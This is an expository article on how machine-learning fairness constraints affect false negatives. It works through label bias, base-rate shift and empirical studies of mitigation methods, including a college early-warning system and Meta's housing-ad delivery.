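Imbalance alone can make a classifier miss every positive, as happened with Song and colleagues' credit data. Of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% became seriously delinquent, which is the positive label. A standard support vector machine, a common type of classifier, missed all of them without any fairness term. Its TPR was zero in both groups, so it satisfied equal opportunity perfectly.

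When Song and colleagues weighted a false negative four times as heavily as a false positive, the false negative rate fell to 64%, but a gap of 12.7 points appeared between the true positive rates of borrowers under 25 and older borrowers. The estimate of the gap is rough, because only about 220 of the delinquent borrowers were under 25. Song and colleagues then kept the 4:1 weighting and added an equal-opportunity penalty. As they strengthened the penalty, the gap narrowed and then widened again.

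## When recorded labels are wrong or the base rate changes

In the examples so far, recorded labels are correct and base rates are the same in training and in use. Neither is guaranteed in practice. Arrest records leave out reoffenders the police never caught, and a disease can become more common after a hospital trains its classifier. The false negative rate calculated from the records can then differ from the real one, and a fairness constraint that seems to reduce accuracy may actually be preventing false negatives.

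### True positives recorded as negatives

Suppose a manager rated employees as good or bad, but wrongly rated a random half of the good employees in one group as bad. If a share s of the people in that group with certain features are truly good, only s/2 have a good rating, so a model trained on the ratings learns scores half as high as they should be. Nobody in the group can score above 1/2, so the classifier that best fits the ratings rejects them all, and its true FNR for the group is 100%.

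The true positive rate is still measurable, though. The good employees whom the manager rated correctly are a random sample of all the good ones, so a classifier that selects 80% of that sample should select about 80% of all good employees. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates between groups, so the comparison is still valid despite the labeling errors.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In each group, 500 are strong applicants, of whom 80% are truly positive, and 500 are weak applicants, of whom 20% are. Group A's labels are correct, but a random half of group B's true positives are labeled negative, so only 40% of its strong applicants and 10% of its weak ones have a positive label. For each constraint, the table shows the group-aware classifier that makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels, and its error rates on the true labels.

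| | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive equality | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True FNR, group A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| True FNR, group B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| True FPR, group A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| True FPR, group B | 0% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Errors on recorded labels | 450 | 550 | 550 | 500 | 650 |
| Errors on true labels | 700 | 400 | 400 | 550 | 500 |

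Under equal opportunity, the classifier can reject everyone in group B only if it also rejects everyone in group A. Rejecting everyone would avoid 100 recorded errors in group B but add 300 in group A, so the classifier accepts the strong applicants in both groups. The overall true FNR falls from 60% to 20%. A developer who checked only the recorded labels would see errors rise from 450 to 550 and conclude that the constraint had reduced accuracy.

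The constraints that use false positive rates do worse, because group B's recorded negatives include 250 mislabelled positives. Accepting group B's strong applicants seems to produce an FPR of 40%, when the true figure is 20%. Under predictive equality, the classifier therefore accepts only half of them. Under equalized odds, it accepts them all, but group A's FPR is raised to 40% to match group B's inflated rate.

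### Blum and Stangl's theorem

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when equal opportunity undoes this kind of damage. In their model, group A's data are correct. Group B makes up a share r of the population, and its data are biased in two ways. First, each true positive stays in the data with probability k₁ and each true negative with probability k₀. Second, each remaining true positive gets a negative label with probability m.

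The theorem assumes that the best possible classifier selects the same share of each group and is wrong about every person with the same probability η, which is below one half. This implies equal base rates. It also assumes unlimited data and a classifier that can use or infer group membership. Enforcing equal opportunity on the biased data then yields the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels, provided that

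(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2m)k₁ − ηk₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)k₀ − η(1 − 2m)k₁] > 0

The first inequality rules out rejecting everyone. The term in square brackets is the number of recorded positives minus the number of recorded negatives among the members of group B who should be accepted, divided by the true number of such members. If mislabelling makes this term negative, rejecting them fits the biased data better than accepting them, and group A's correct labels have to outweigh that. Similarly, the second inequality rules out accepting everyone.

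In the example, η is 0.2, m is 0.5 and nobody is missing, so the first inequality holds as long as group B makes up less than 75% of the population. With 1,000 people in group A and 4,000 in group B, rejecting everyone gives 1,500 recorded errors and the best classifier gives 1,600, so equal opportunity raises group A's true FNR from 20% to 100% and does not help group B. If group B is at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4, both inequalities hold no matter how severe the bias is, unless it erases all of group B's positives.

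When some people are missing from the data but nobody is mislabelled, both error rates measured on the data are correct, and equalized odds works under the same condition as equal opportunity. Demographic parity fails. In Blum and Stangl's example, the base rate is one half and group B's data has lost half of its positives. A perfect classifier selects half of group A but only a third of the people left in group B's data, so demographic parity rules it out.

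They report similar limits for parity when mislabelling is the only problem. But mislabelling doesn't remove anyone from the data, so the best classifier still selects the same share of each group, and in the table above, enforcing parity produces that classifier.

A developer who knows that the two groups' true base rates are equal could instead reweight the data. In the example, counting each of group B's recorded positives three times restores its base rate to 50%. This can fail when both biases are present. If the true base rate is 25%, half of the positives are mislabeled and two thirds of the negatives are missing, the recorded base rate is still 25%, so the data appears to need no correction.

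Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed a more general reweighting method. They assume that the true labels satisfy the fairness criterion and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. For demographic parity, this again means assuming that the groups have equal base rates.

### A constraint can hold while false negatives rise

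In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2024), Sharma and Deshpande extend the theorem. They start from a formula for what the two biases do to a true score s in group B:

recorded score = (1 − m)s / [s + c(1 − s)], where c = k₀/k₁

The recorded score rises with s, so the bias preserves the ranking within the group, and moving the group's threshold can in principle undo the bias. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two inequalities are both necessary and sufficient in the original setting. The inequalities remain sufficient if the chance of error varies from person to person but never exceeds η.

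For other populations, their main result concerns a classifier that may abstain when a score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. It guarantees the right decision only for people with clear scores, and only if the abstaining classifier satisfies equal opportunity among them. (Their condition for demographic parity needs care. Taken literally, it also covers cases like Blum and Stangl's, where the best classifier violates parity on the biased data.)

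Clear scores matter because thresholds can move between them without changing any decisions, as in the example, where every true score is 0.2 or 0.8. Suppose instead that true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in two equal groups, and that half of group B's positives again have the wrong label. Equal opportunity gives both groups the same threshold. If s is the true score, the best shared threshold on the recorded labels is s = 2/3, where the average of s and s/2 reaches 1/2.

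Both groups then have a true FNR of 44%. This is an improvement on the unconstrained classifier, whose FNR is 25% in group A and 100% in group B, but with correct labels both groups would have had 25%. The constraint spreads the errors caused by the wrong labels across both groups, so group A has more false negatives than before.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) prove this more generally in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*. When label errors multiply all the disadvantaged group's scores by the same factor below one, classifiers that satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity on the recorded labels also satisfy that constraint on the true labels, but this does not hold for equal false positive rates. Under all three constraints, the thresholds for both groups are at least as high as they would be with correct labels. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are therefore robust in that they still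 hold, but false negatives measured against the true labels can rise in both groups.

They also tested this on credit scores by lowering the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Without a constraint, even fairly mild bias led the simulated lender to reject every Black borrower. Each constraint prevented that. Thresholds rose less under equal opportunity than under demographic parity or equalized odds. In tests on the Adult income data and a German credit dataset, some constrained classifiers were more accurate on correct labels than unconstrained ones trained on the same biased data.

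Which constraints still hold depends on which labels are wrong. If some unqualified members of the advantaged group have positive labels, Liao and Naghizadeh find that demographic parity and predictive equality still hold but equal opportunity generally fails. In this case, the group's recorded negatives are a random sample of its unqualified members, but its recorded positives include both qualified and unqualified members.

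Label errors in both directions can make equal opportunity harmful. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which group A's labels are correct and a random quarter of group B's are wrong. A single classifier for both groups that satisfies equal opportunity has a TPR of 50% in each group on the recorded labels, but its true TPR is 50% in group A and 67% in group B.

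Their counts also show what the constraint does to false negatives. Without it, the most accurate single classifier on the recorded labels would miss 100 of the 500 true positives, all of them in group B. With it, the classifier misses 100 in each group. (In another of their examples, the constraint seems to cut group A's TPR from 100% to 50%. But accepting everyone would also satisfy that constraint, with 110 recorded errors instead of 250, so the harm there should be false positives.)

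### Label errors that depend on a person's features

All of these results assume that label errors are random among people with the same true label and group. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) notes that errors which also depend on a person's features are often related to discrimination, so the assumption may fail when discrimination is present, which is when it matters most.

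In the example with 2,000 applicants, suppose all 250 mislabelled positives in group B are strong applicants. Accepting group B's strong applicants now seems to give a TPR of 60%, although the true figure is still 80%, so equal opportunity no longer allows the best classifier. The most accurate choice on the recorded labels is to accept all of group B's strong applicants and reject a random quarter of group A's. Group A's true FNR rises from 20% to 40%, while group B's stays at 20%.

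Criminal justice data probably contain errors of this kind. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes two people who behave alike but live in differently policed neighbourhoods. The one in the more heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested, so adding neighbourhood to a model can improve its predictions of arrests while making its predictions of behaviour worse.

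Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculate how far such errors could distort the FNR on COMPAS, where "positive" means that a defendant reoffends. Let u be the share of a group who reoffended without an arrest, and suppose there are no false arrests. The true FNR is lowest if the classifier flagged all of these hidden reoffenders, and highest if it flagged none:

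lowest = (recorded false negatives) / (recorded positives + u)

highest = (recorded false negatives + u) / (recorded positives + u)

In the data, 39% of white defendants are recorded as reoffending, and the recorded FNR for this group is 48%. If their true reoffending rate were 51%, the same as the recorded rate for Black defendants, then u, the share of the group whose reoffending went unrecorded, would be 12%, and their true FNR could be anywhere from about 37% to 60%. The true FNR is higher than the recorded one whenever the classifier misses unrecorded reoffenders more often than recorded ones. Fogliato and colleagues think this is likely, but they caution that the problem varies by offence. The limited evidence suggests that unequal policing matters little for violent crime arrests and most for drug arrests.

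*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in which a hospital uses past health costs as a label for medical need. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with better access, so the ones the classifier selects may be sicker than other selected patients, even under equalized odds. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), constraining the gap in selection rates is not enough to undo this bias.

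Akpinar and colleagues also simulated Blum and Stangl's setting with limited data, using equalized odds. Even simple models needed a lot of data to recover from missing positives. With smaller datasets and mild or moderate bias, the constrained model did no better than an unconstrained one. When true base rates or label errors differed by group, equalized odds could not recover the best classifier, because that classifier violated the constraint.

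Few real datasets contain both kinds of label. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses one that covers 856 students and includes both people's guesses about how each student would do and the actual results. Among models trained on the guesses, the fairer ones tended to be more accurate on the actual results. This fits the theory, but the dataset is small, and accuracy doesn't measure false negatives separately.

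### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Missing positives are one form of a more general problem, in which the base rate in the training data differs from the base rate in use. If the features of positives stay the same, and so do the features of negatives, researchers call this label shift. A developer can then correct the scores with Bayes' rule. Write the odds of a probability p as p/(1 − p). The correction is

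new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate) / (odds of the old base rate)

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on a population where 10% of patients have a disease and uses it on one where 30% do. The odds of disease rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86. A score of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 3.86 gives odds of 0.96, so a patient with that score actually has about a 49% chance of having the disease.

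If the base rate rises from 10% to 30%, an old score of 0.5 now means a 79% chance of disease, so a threshold of 0.5 is far too strict. The threshold that minimizes errors is 0.21 on the old scale. A classifier trained where positives are rare will therefore miss more of them than it should when they become common, even if training went well. If the base rate instead falls from 30% to 10%, an uncorrected classifier produces too many false positives.

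The correction needs well-calibrated scores and an estimate of the new base rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident, so developers should calibrate the scores before applying the correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction leaves any error in a score's log-odds unchanged.

For the base rate, the developer can use the selection rate, which needs no new labels:

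selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

The hospital classifier in the first section had a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 3.3%, and it flagged 9% of patients. If the same classifier later flags 20.3%, the base rate must have risen to about 30%.

### Which constraints survive a change in base rates

Under label shift, a fixed classifier keeps the same TPR and FPR, because each rate is calculated only among people with the same true label. If the classifier satisfied equal opportunity, predictive equality or equalized odds before the shift, it still does. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves this for base rates that change by different amounts in different groups.

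Demographic parity usually fails when base rates change, because selection rates depend on them. Suppose the hospital's patients form two groups, and in each group 10% have the disease and the classifier flags 9%. If the disease spreads to 30% of one group, the classifier will flag 20.3% of that group and still 9% of the other. Asiaee and Aryan show that a classifier that is better than chance in both groups can satisfy parity before and after a shift only if the change in base rate, multiplied by the difference between TPR and FPR, happens to be the same for both groups.

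Restoring parity can mean missing more sick patients. If the hospital cut the affected group's selection rate back to 9%, it could flag at most 30% of that group's sick members, so the group's FNR would be at least 70%. It could instead flag more people in the other group, but this would mostly add false positives.

Constraints that still hold after the base rate changes can also hide a problem. The hospital's FNR stays at 40% after the shift, but the hospital now misses 120 patients per 1,000 instead of 40. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard group, the most accurate classifier under equalized odds rejected everyone at a base rate of 10%. If both base rates rose to 30%, that classifier would still satisfy equalized odds, but its FNR would be 100%, while the best common classifier would have an FNR of 40% and an FPR of 10%. Correcting each group's scores and keeping the old thresholds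 isn't enough either. If the groups' base rates changed by different amounts, the effective cutoffs also move by different amounts and the true positive rates diverge, so the developer has to fit the thresholds again.

Asiaee and Aryan tested their results in simulations. As base rates shifted, the gap in error rates stayed near 0.03, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost zero to over 0.2. They then swapped the two groups' base rates, from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%, which left a gap in selection rates of 0.106. New thresholds reduced this gap to 0.020 with corrected scores and 0.023 with uncorrected scores, so the correction contributed little to parity. With the new thresholds, accuracy fell by about two percentage points and the gap in error rates grew from 0.029 to about 0.15.

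None of this holds if the features of positives or negatives change. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh et al., 2021) gives the example of a flu classifier that uses body temperature. Some sites rely on patients' own readings and others on clinicians' measurements, so the same illness can produce different recorded temperatures. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds at one site may therefore violate it at another.

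The base rate can also rise because the mix of people changes. If a clinic starts to see older patients, and the risk at each age stays the same, scores that correctly accounted for age are still correct. The odds correction would make them too high. Error rates can change even though the scores are still correct. A developer who sees the base rate rise therefore needs to know why before changing the scores.

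## What studies of mitigation methods and real systems have measured

In experiments, fairness methods have raised false negatives in some settings and lowered them in others. Few studies report false negative rates directly. Most report accuracy and the gap between groups, so readers have to work out the errors from whatever acceptance rates the study includes.

### Parity methods that accept fewer people

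Two models can have the same accuracy and the same gap between groups while accepting very different numbers of people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, looked for such differences on five datasets. On each dataset, they trained a neural network for accuracy alone, then applied several fairness methods, choosing settings that gave similar accuracy and gaps where possible.

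On the Adult income data, where "positive" means earning over $50,000, the network trained for accuracy classified 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women as positive. The table shows three methods that brought those rates close together. Learning fair representations transforms the data to hide group membership. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second model, which is trained to predict each person's group from the classifier's predictions. Reject option classification changes only decisions where the classifier's predicted probability is near the cutoff.

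| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Accuracy | Overall FNR | Overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 27.9% | 8.8% | 84.5% | 37% | 8% |
| Learning fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% | 81.7% | 52% | 7% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% | 83.2% | 55% | 4% |
| Reject option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% | 82.3% | 67% | 1% |

Krco and colleagues don't report error rates for these parity models, but these can be calculated using the identity FN − FP = P − S. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, put the share of positives in Adult at 31% for men, 11% for women and 24.8% overall. Men therefore make up about 69% of the people and 86% of the positives. Combined with these shares, the acceptance rates give the difference between false negatives and false positives, and the accuracy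 gives their sum. As a check, the true positive rates that Krco and colleagues report for the unconstrained network (65% for men and 57% for women) imply an FNR of 36%, close to the 37% in the table.

All three methods raised the overall FNR by 15 to 30 points and lowered accuracy by one to three points. Reject option classification left the women's acceptance rate unchanged and lowered the men's rate to match it. Someone who compared only accuracy and the gap would have seen little difference between this model and the other two.

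Most of the added false negatives came from accepting fewer people. Under reject option classification, false negatives rose by about 7.5 percentage points as a share of the population. Extra errors account for 1.1 of those points and the drop in acceptances for the other 6.4. If the method had lost the same accuracy but accepted as many people as before, the false negative rate would have risen by about four points instead of 30.

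Results on the other datasets were more mixed. In Dutch census data, where "positive" means having a prestigious job, all three methods cut accuracy by eight or nine points and reduced acceptances, so false negatives rose. On COMPAS, where "positive" means not reoffending, reject option classification again left the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate unchanged (39.7% for Black defendants) and cut the other group's from 74.3% to 41.9%. Adversarial debiasing instead raised the acceptance rate for Black defendants by 17 points and lowered it for white defendants by 13.5, while accuracy fell by less than one point. If at least half of the defendants are Black, total false negatives fell.

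A classifier can become more accurate and still produce more false negatives. On a bank marketing dataset, learning fair representations raised accuracy from 89.8% to 90.6%. It also cut the acceptance rate among customers aged 33 to 60 from 15.3% to 9.3%, and raised it among other customers only from 6.7% to 7.9%. If customers aged 33 to 60 make up more than about 28% of the total, the model missed more positives than before.

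### When the number selected is fixed

A lender can respond to a constraint by making fewer loans, but a public programme with 500 places will normally fill all of them. When the number of people selected is fixed, false negatives rise by half as much as total errors, according to the formula in the first section, so the rise is small whenever the loss of accuracy is small.

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) reported that improving fairness caused little loss of accuracy when the number of people selected was fixed. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people need a programme with 500 places, and 60% of those selected need it (a precision of 60%). The programme reaches 300 of the 1,000, so the false negative rate (FNR) is 70%. If a fairness constraint lowers precision to 59%, the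 programme reaches 295 and the FNR rises to 70.5%.

This finding is compatible with the results on Adult, where accuracy also fell only slightly but the number of acceptances wasn't fixed. Krco and colleagues point out that an employer with a set number of jobs couldn't use some of these methods as they stand, because those methods change how many people get hired. Even with a fixed total, one group's FNR can rise by a lot if places move from that group to another.

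### Equalized odds on the same datasets

Krco and colleagues do report error rates for equalized odds. The table lists them as percentages, starting with the group that originally had the higher acceptance rate.

| Dataset and groups | TPR, no constraint | TPR, threshold optimizer | TPR, adversarial | FPR, no constraint | FPR, threshold optimizer | FPR, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
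| Adult (men / women) | 65 / 57 | 54 / 57 | 55 / 63 | 11 / 2 | 7 / 5 | 9 / 6 |
| Dutch census (men / women) | 85 / 75 | 68 / 69 | 80 / 81 | 32 / 7 | 10 / 10 | 30 / 28 |
| COMPAS (white / Black) | 88 / 63 | 78 / 77 | 80 / 78 | 46 / 21 | 31 / 30 | 53 / 50 |
| Bank (33–60 / other ages) | 56 / 45 | 73 / 70 | 50 / 50 | 7 / 3 | 12 / 8 | 7 / 5 |
| Credit (men / women) | 43 / 42 | 39 / 40 | 34 / 32 | 8 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 5 / 5 |

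(The study's results label the Bank groups male and female, but its description of the dataset gives age as the attribute.)

Both groups' true positive rates fell in three of the ten cases (the threshold optimizer on the Dutch and Credit data, and adversarial debiasing on Credit). Both rose in one case, the threshold optimizer on Bank, by 17 and 25 points. On Adult, the threshold optimizer lowered men's true positive rate by 11 points and left women's unchanged. The only increase for women was in the share of low earners whom the model wrongly accepted.

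The two methods also produced very different error rates on the same data, the Dutch census. The threshold optimizer cut the men's false positive rate from 32% to 10% and raised the women's from 7% to 10%. Adversarial debiasing left the men's rate almost unchanged, at 30%, and raised the women's to 28%. Both models came close to equalized odds, but the threshold optimizer missed almost a third of the positives, compared with a fifth for adversarial debiasing.

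In the Credit rows, "positive" appears to mean defaulting. The dataset description lists "no default" as the desirable outcome, but the accuracy and error rates are consistent with each other only if about 22% of people are positive. The extra false negatives would then be customers whose default the model failed to predict.

Which people become false negatives depends partly on the fairness method and the random seed used in training. Krco and colleagues found that, in each dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision was changed by at least one fairness method had it changed by all of them. Results also varied between runs of the same method. Adversarial debiasing for parity changed 11.6% of decisions on Adult in an average run, but only 4.2% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. A high-earning man classified correctly in one run could therefore become a false negative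 when the model is retrained with a different seed.

### Seventeen methods and 938 applications

Krco and colleagues tested only a few methods. In a 2022 study, Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on eight prediction tasks with seven types of model. One method was unavailable for two of the tasks, so they tested 938 combinations, running each 50 times.

Performance fell significantly in 42% to 66% of the combinations, depending on which of 11 measures was used, and accuracy fell most often. The gap between groups narrowed significantly in only 46% of combinations, averaged over four measures of the gap.

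Two of the 11 measures were recall for the favourable class, which is the share of truly favourable cases that the model identifies, and recall for the unfavourable class. If "positive" means the favourable outcome, these are the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so the first falls as false negatives rise and the second falls as false positives rise. Changes in the two had a rank correlation of −0.888, and the correlation was significantly negative in all 56 pairings of task and model. A method that added false negatives therefore usually removed false positives, and vice versa. If the methods had simply made models worse, both recalls would have tended to fall together.

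This suggests that the methods mostly shift the balance between accepting and rejecting, as moving a threshold would. The correlation doesn't show which direction was more common, but it does show that both kinds of error need reporting. Accuracy is no substitute, because the amount of accuracy a method lost is almost no guide to whether it missed more positives. The correlation between changes in accuracy and changes in favourable recall was −0.052, which isn't significantly different from zero.

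Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, correlated more strongly with favourable recall (0.446) than with unfavourable recall (−0.102). This would be expected if favourable recall changed more. In three of the five datasets, only 13% to 25% of cases have the favourable outcome, so the same number of changed decisions affects favourable recall more than unfavourable recall.

Chen and colleagues also ranked the methods by how well they preserved each measure, with 1 as the best rank. Some of them lean in a clear direction:

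| Method | Average rank, favourable recall | Average rank, unfavourable recall |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 10 | 7 |
| Reject option classification, for parity | 10 | 7 |
| Reweighting | 9 | 7 |
| Optimized pre-processing | 8 | 11 |
| Calibrated equalized odds, for equal FNR | 7 | 10 |
| Meta fair classifier, for equal false discovery rates | 7 | 10 |

The first two methods also cut acceptances most on Adult in Krco and colleagues' experiments, so the two studies agree on them. Of all 17 methods, seven ranked worse on favourable recall than on unfavourable recall, six ranked better and four ranked the same. These counts can't be used to judge fairness methods as a whole, because ranks only compare the methods with each other.

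The study found that methods gave worse trade-offs between fairness and performance on imbalanced data. They did best on COMPAS, the most balanced dataset, and worst on Bank, where 87% of customers have the negative label. Part of this difference may come from the baseline the study compared each method with, which replaces a random share of the predictions with the majority class. On Bank, replacing all of them means rejecting everyone, which is 87% accurate and leaves no gap in selection rates or true positive rates. That is harder for a useful method to beat than the same baseline on COMPAS, where predicting the majority class is only about 55% accurate.

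### Why equal and opposite changes don't cancel out

*Software Fairness Dilemma* reports the effects separately for each group. Across 256 pairings of method and task, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell in about half and rose in only 19. The disadvantaged group's rate rose in slightly more than half and fell in only 11.

On average, reweighting the training data lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate by 5.8 points and raised the disadvantaged group's by 5.5. Fair-SMOTE, which adds artificial examples until every combination of group and label is equally common, lowered the advantaged group's rate by 3.5 points and raised the disadvantaged group's by 8.1. Some tasks had much larger changes. On one, Fair-SMOTE cut the advantaged group's true positive rate from 54% to 18%.

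Equalized odds post-processing, which changes some predictions at random, gave a worse trade-off. The advantaged group's true positive rate fell by 4.3 points, while the disadvantaged group's rose by 2.5. The advantaged group's false positive rate fell by 1.1 points, while the disadvantaged group's rose by 5.7. A net loss of this kind is expected because random changes waste some of the information in the scores.

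Chen and colleagues call the overall pattern zero-sum, but equal and opposite changes in two groups' rates can still change the total number of false negatives if one group has more positives. On Adult, men hold about 86% of the positives, so if their true positive rate falls by one point, the women's must rise by about six points to keep that total the same. In Krco and colleagues' table, adversarial debiasing for equalized odds lowered the men's rate by ten points and raised the women's by six, and the overall FNR rose by about eight points.

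This effect depends on each group's share of the positives. The advantaged group usually has the higher base rate, so it has most of the positives unless it is much smaller. If the disadvantaged group has more of them, the same changes in rates would reduce total false negatives.

### An early warning system at an Ontario college

Many colleges buy software that predicts which new students will fail to finish, so advisors can offer them help. The college typically sees the scores but can't change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what such a college could do about fairness, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The vendor's model wasn't available for experiments, so they built a replica of the same general type. They then applied six methods that adjust a model's outputs and tested the results on 42,138 students.

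Here, "positive" means predicted to succeed. A false negative is a student who would have succeeded but whom the system flags as at risk, which takes up an advisor's time and may stigmatize the student. A false positive is a struggling student whom the system fails to flag to an advisor.

The table shows the results of using the methods to reduce disparities by gender. The numbers are per 1,000 students, calculated from the rates that McConvey and colleagues report for men and women. About 738 of every 1,000 students succeeded.

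| | Flagged as at risk | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 176 | 37 | 123 |
| Reject option | 216 | 60 | 106 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 517 | 286 | 31 |
| Modification with bias scores | 61 | 3 | 204 |

Group-balanced conformal prediction, as adapted for this study, sets a separate threshold for each group so that about half of its members get a positive prediction. It came closest to demographic parity but increased false negatives almost eightfold. True positive rates fell by 29 to 48 points in every sizeable group, whether students were grouped by age, gender or residency.

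If 74% of students succeed and the system predicts success for only 48%, at least a quarter of all students must be false negatives, however good the scores are. The researchers chose the 50% target, and a target near the original selection rate of 82% would also have satisfied parity. McConvey and colleagues note that with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, flagging half the students gives each advisor about 100 to contact in the first weeks of term, which makes the flags useless for deciding whom to see first.

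By contrast, modification with bias scores nearly eliminated false negatives. This method flips selected predictions until the gap in true positive rates is at most five percentage points. It also increased false positives, which here are struggling students who went unflagged, from 123 to 204 per 1,000.

Just 42 students in the test data, whose gender the college had recorded as unknown, may have caused most of that. Men's and women's true positive rates differed by only 3.5 points before the adjustment, which was already within the tolerance. Of the 42 students, 18 succeeded, and the original model had identified 12 of them. This third group probably triggered the constraint, and the method changed 4,842 predictions to satisfy it.

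The reject option added false negatives because its implementation treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and everyone else as favoured. For gender, it therefore turned borderline predictions for nearly all men and women into rejections. For residency, it helped international students, who were the smaller group but already had the higher rate of positive predictions (92%, against 76% for domestic students), which widened the gap. When McConvey and colleagues reran the method with domestic students as the disadvantaged group, the gap shrank from 16 points to 9, and the false positive rate for domestic students rose from 44% to 50%.

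Whether these results count as more missed positives depends on which outcome is coded as positive. If "positive" meant at risk, the original system would have a false negative rate of 47%. Group-balanced conformal prediction would cut it to 12%, and modification with bias scores would raise it to 78%. A college that used modification with bias scores to find struggling students would therefore miss most of them, even though the method has very high true positive rates under the study's own coding.

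The exact figures come from the replica and may not match the vendor's system. The replica was probably easier to work with than a commercial model, because the researchers had balanced its training data.

### Housing ads on Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs one of the few large fairness interventions that outsiders have tested in live use. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to keep the gender and estimated racial mix of each housing ad's audience close to that of the people eligible to see it. Its Variance Reduction System measures who has seen an ad and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for individual users to correct any imbalance.

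Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same ads with and without Meta's mitigation system. The ads were for products and services other than housing, and the researchers switched the system on by declaring an ad to be about housing. They ran 36 pairs of ads for 24 hours each, with a budget of $20 per ad and audiences balanced by race and gender.

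The system reduced imbalance. The racial mix of the people reached deviated from the estimated eligible mix by more than 10% in all 18 tests without the system and by less than 10% in all 18 with it. But the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%.

Six of the pairs used an ad for a hair product that Meta's ordinary algorithm showed mostly to Black users and women. In four of these pairs, both groups being compared saw the ad less often when the system was on. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell considerably and the other's did not rise by a comparable amount. Six pairs is a small sample, and the two versions of each ad ran on separate audiences, where competition from other advertisers may have differed. The overall fall in reach is better supported because it is based on all 36 pairs.

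These results measure the selection rate, which is the share of users shown the ad, and not the false negative rate, because nobody knows which users would have wanted the ad. If the system shows the ad to fewer users without getting better at finding interested ones, more of the interested users miss it.

The settlement permits this outcome because it limits the imbalance but sets no minimum for how many people an ad must reach. It also counts impressions, the number of times an ad appears, rather than the number of people who see it. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, which would count as perfectly balanced.

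They then tried a simpler approach, splitting each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in each racial and gender group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. This shows that a good part of the lost reach came from Meta's design rather than from the goal of a balanced audience. It doesn't show that splitting the budget reaches as many people as an ad with no fairness intervention, because the comparison was with Meta's system.

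### The objection to levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that common fairness methods address only the difference between groups. If a screening programme misses 20% of cancers in one group and 30% in another, raising the first group's miss rate to 30% would satisfy equal opportunity just as well as lowering the second group's to 20%, but it would harm the first group without helping the second. They call the view behind such methods strict egalitarianism, because on this view equality is valuable even when nobody gains.

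Zietlow and colleagues found this effect in image classifiers, and Chen and colleagues cite similar findings by Maheshwari and colleagues for image and text tasks with several sensitive attributes. Reject option classification on the Adult dataset is a clear example, since it cut men's acceptance rate by two thirds without changing women's.

The counts in *Software Fairness Dilemma* partly support the view that such cases are unusual in the tables of personal data that lenders, employers and courts use. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate fell in only 11 of 256 pairings. But levelling down requires only that one group loses and nobody gains, so it can also happen when only the advantaged group loses. The disadvantaged group had no significant gain in 114 pairings, and the study doesn't report how many of those involved a loss for the advantaged group. Levelling down could therefore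 have occurred in up to 45% of pairings.

Defenders of equality constraints can also attribute the harm to the training objective, or to a choice such as the 50% target in Ontario, because a constraint on the gap permits levelling up as well as levelling down. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that better options exist. When they applied the strongest of their eight methods only to members of the disadvantaged groups, those groups still benefited and the advantaged groups lost nothing. The overall selection rate was about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone.

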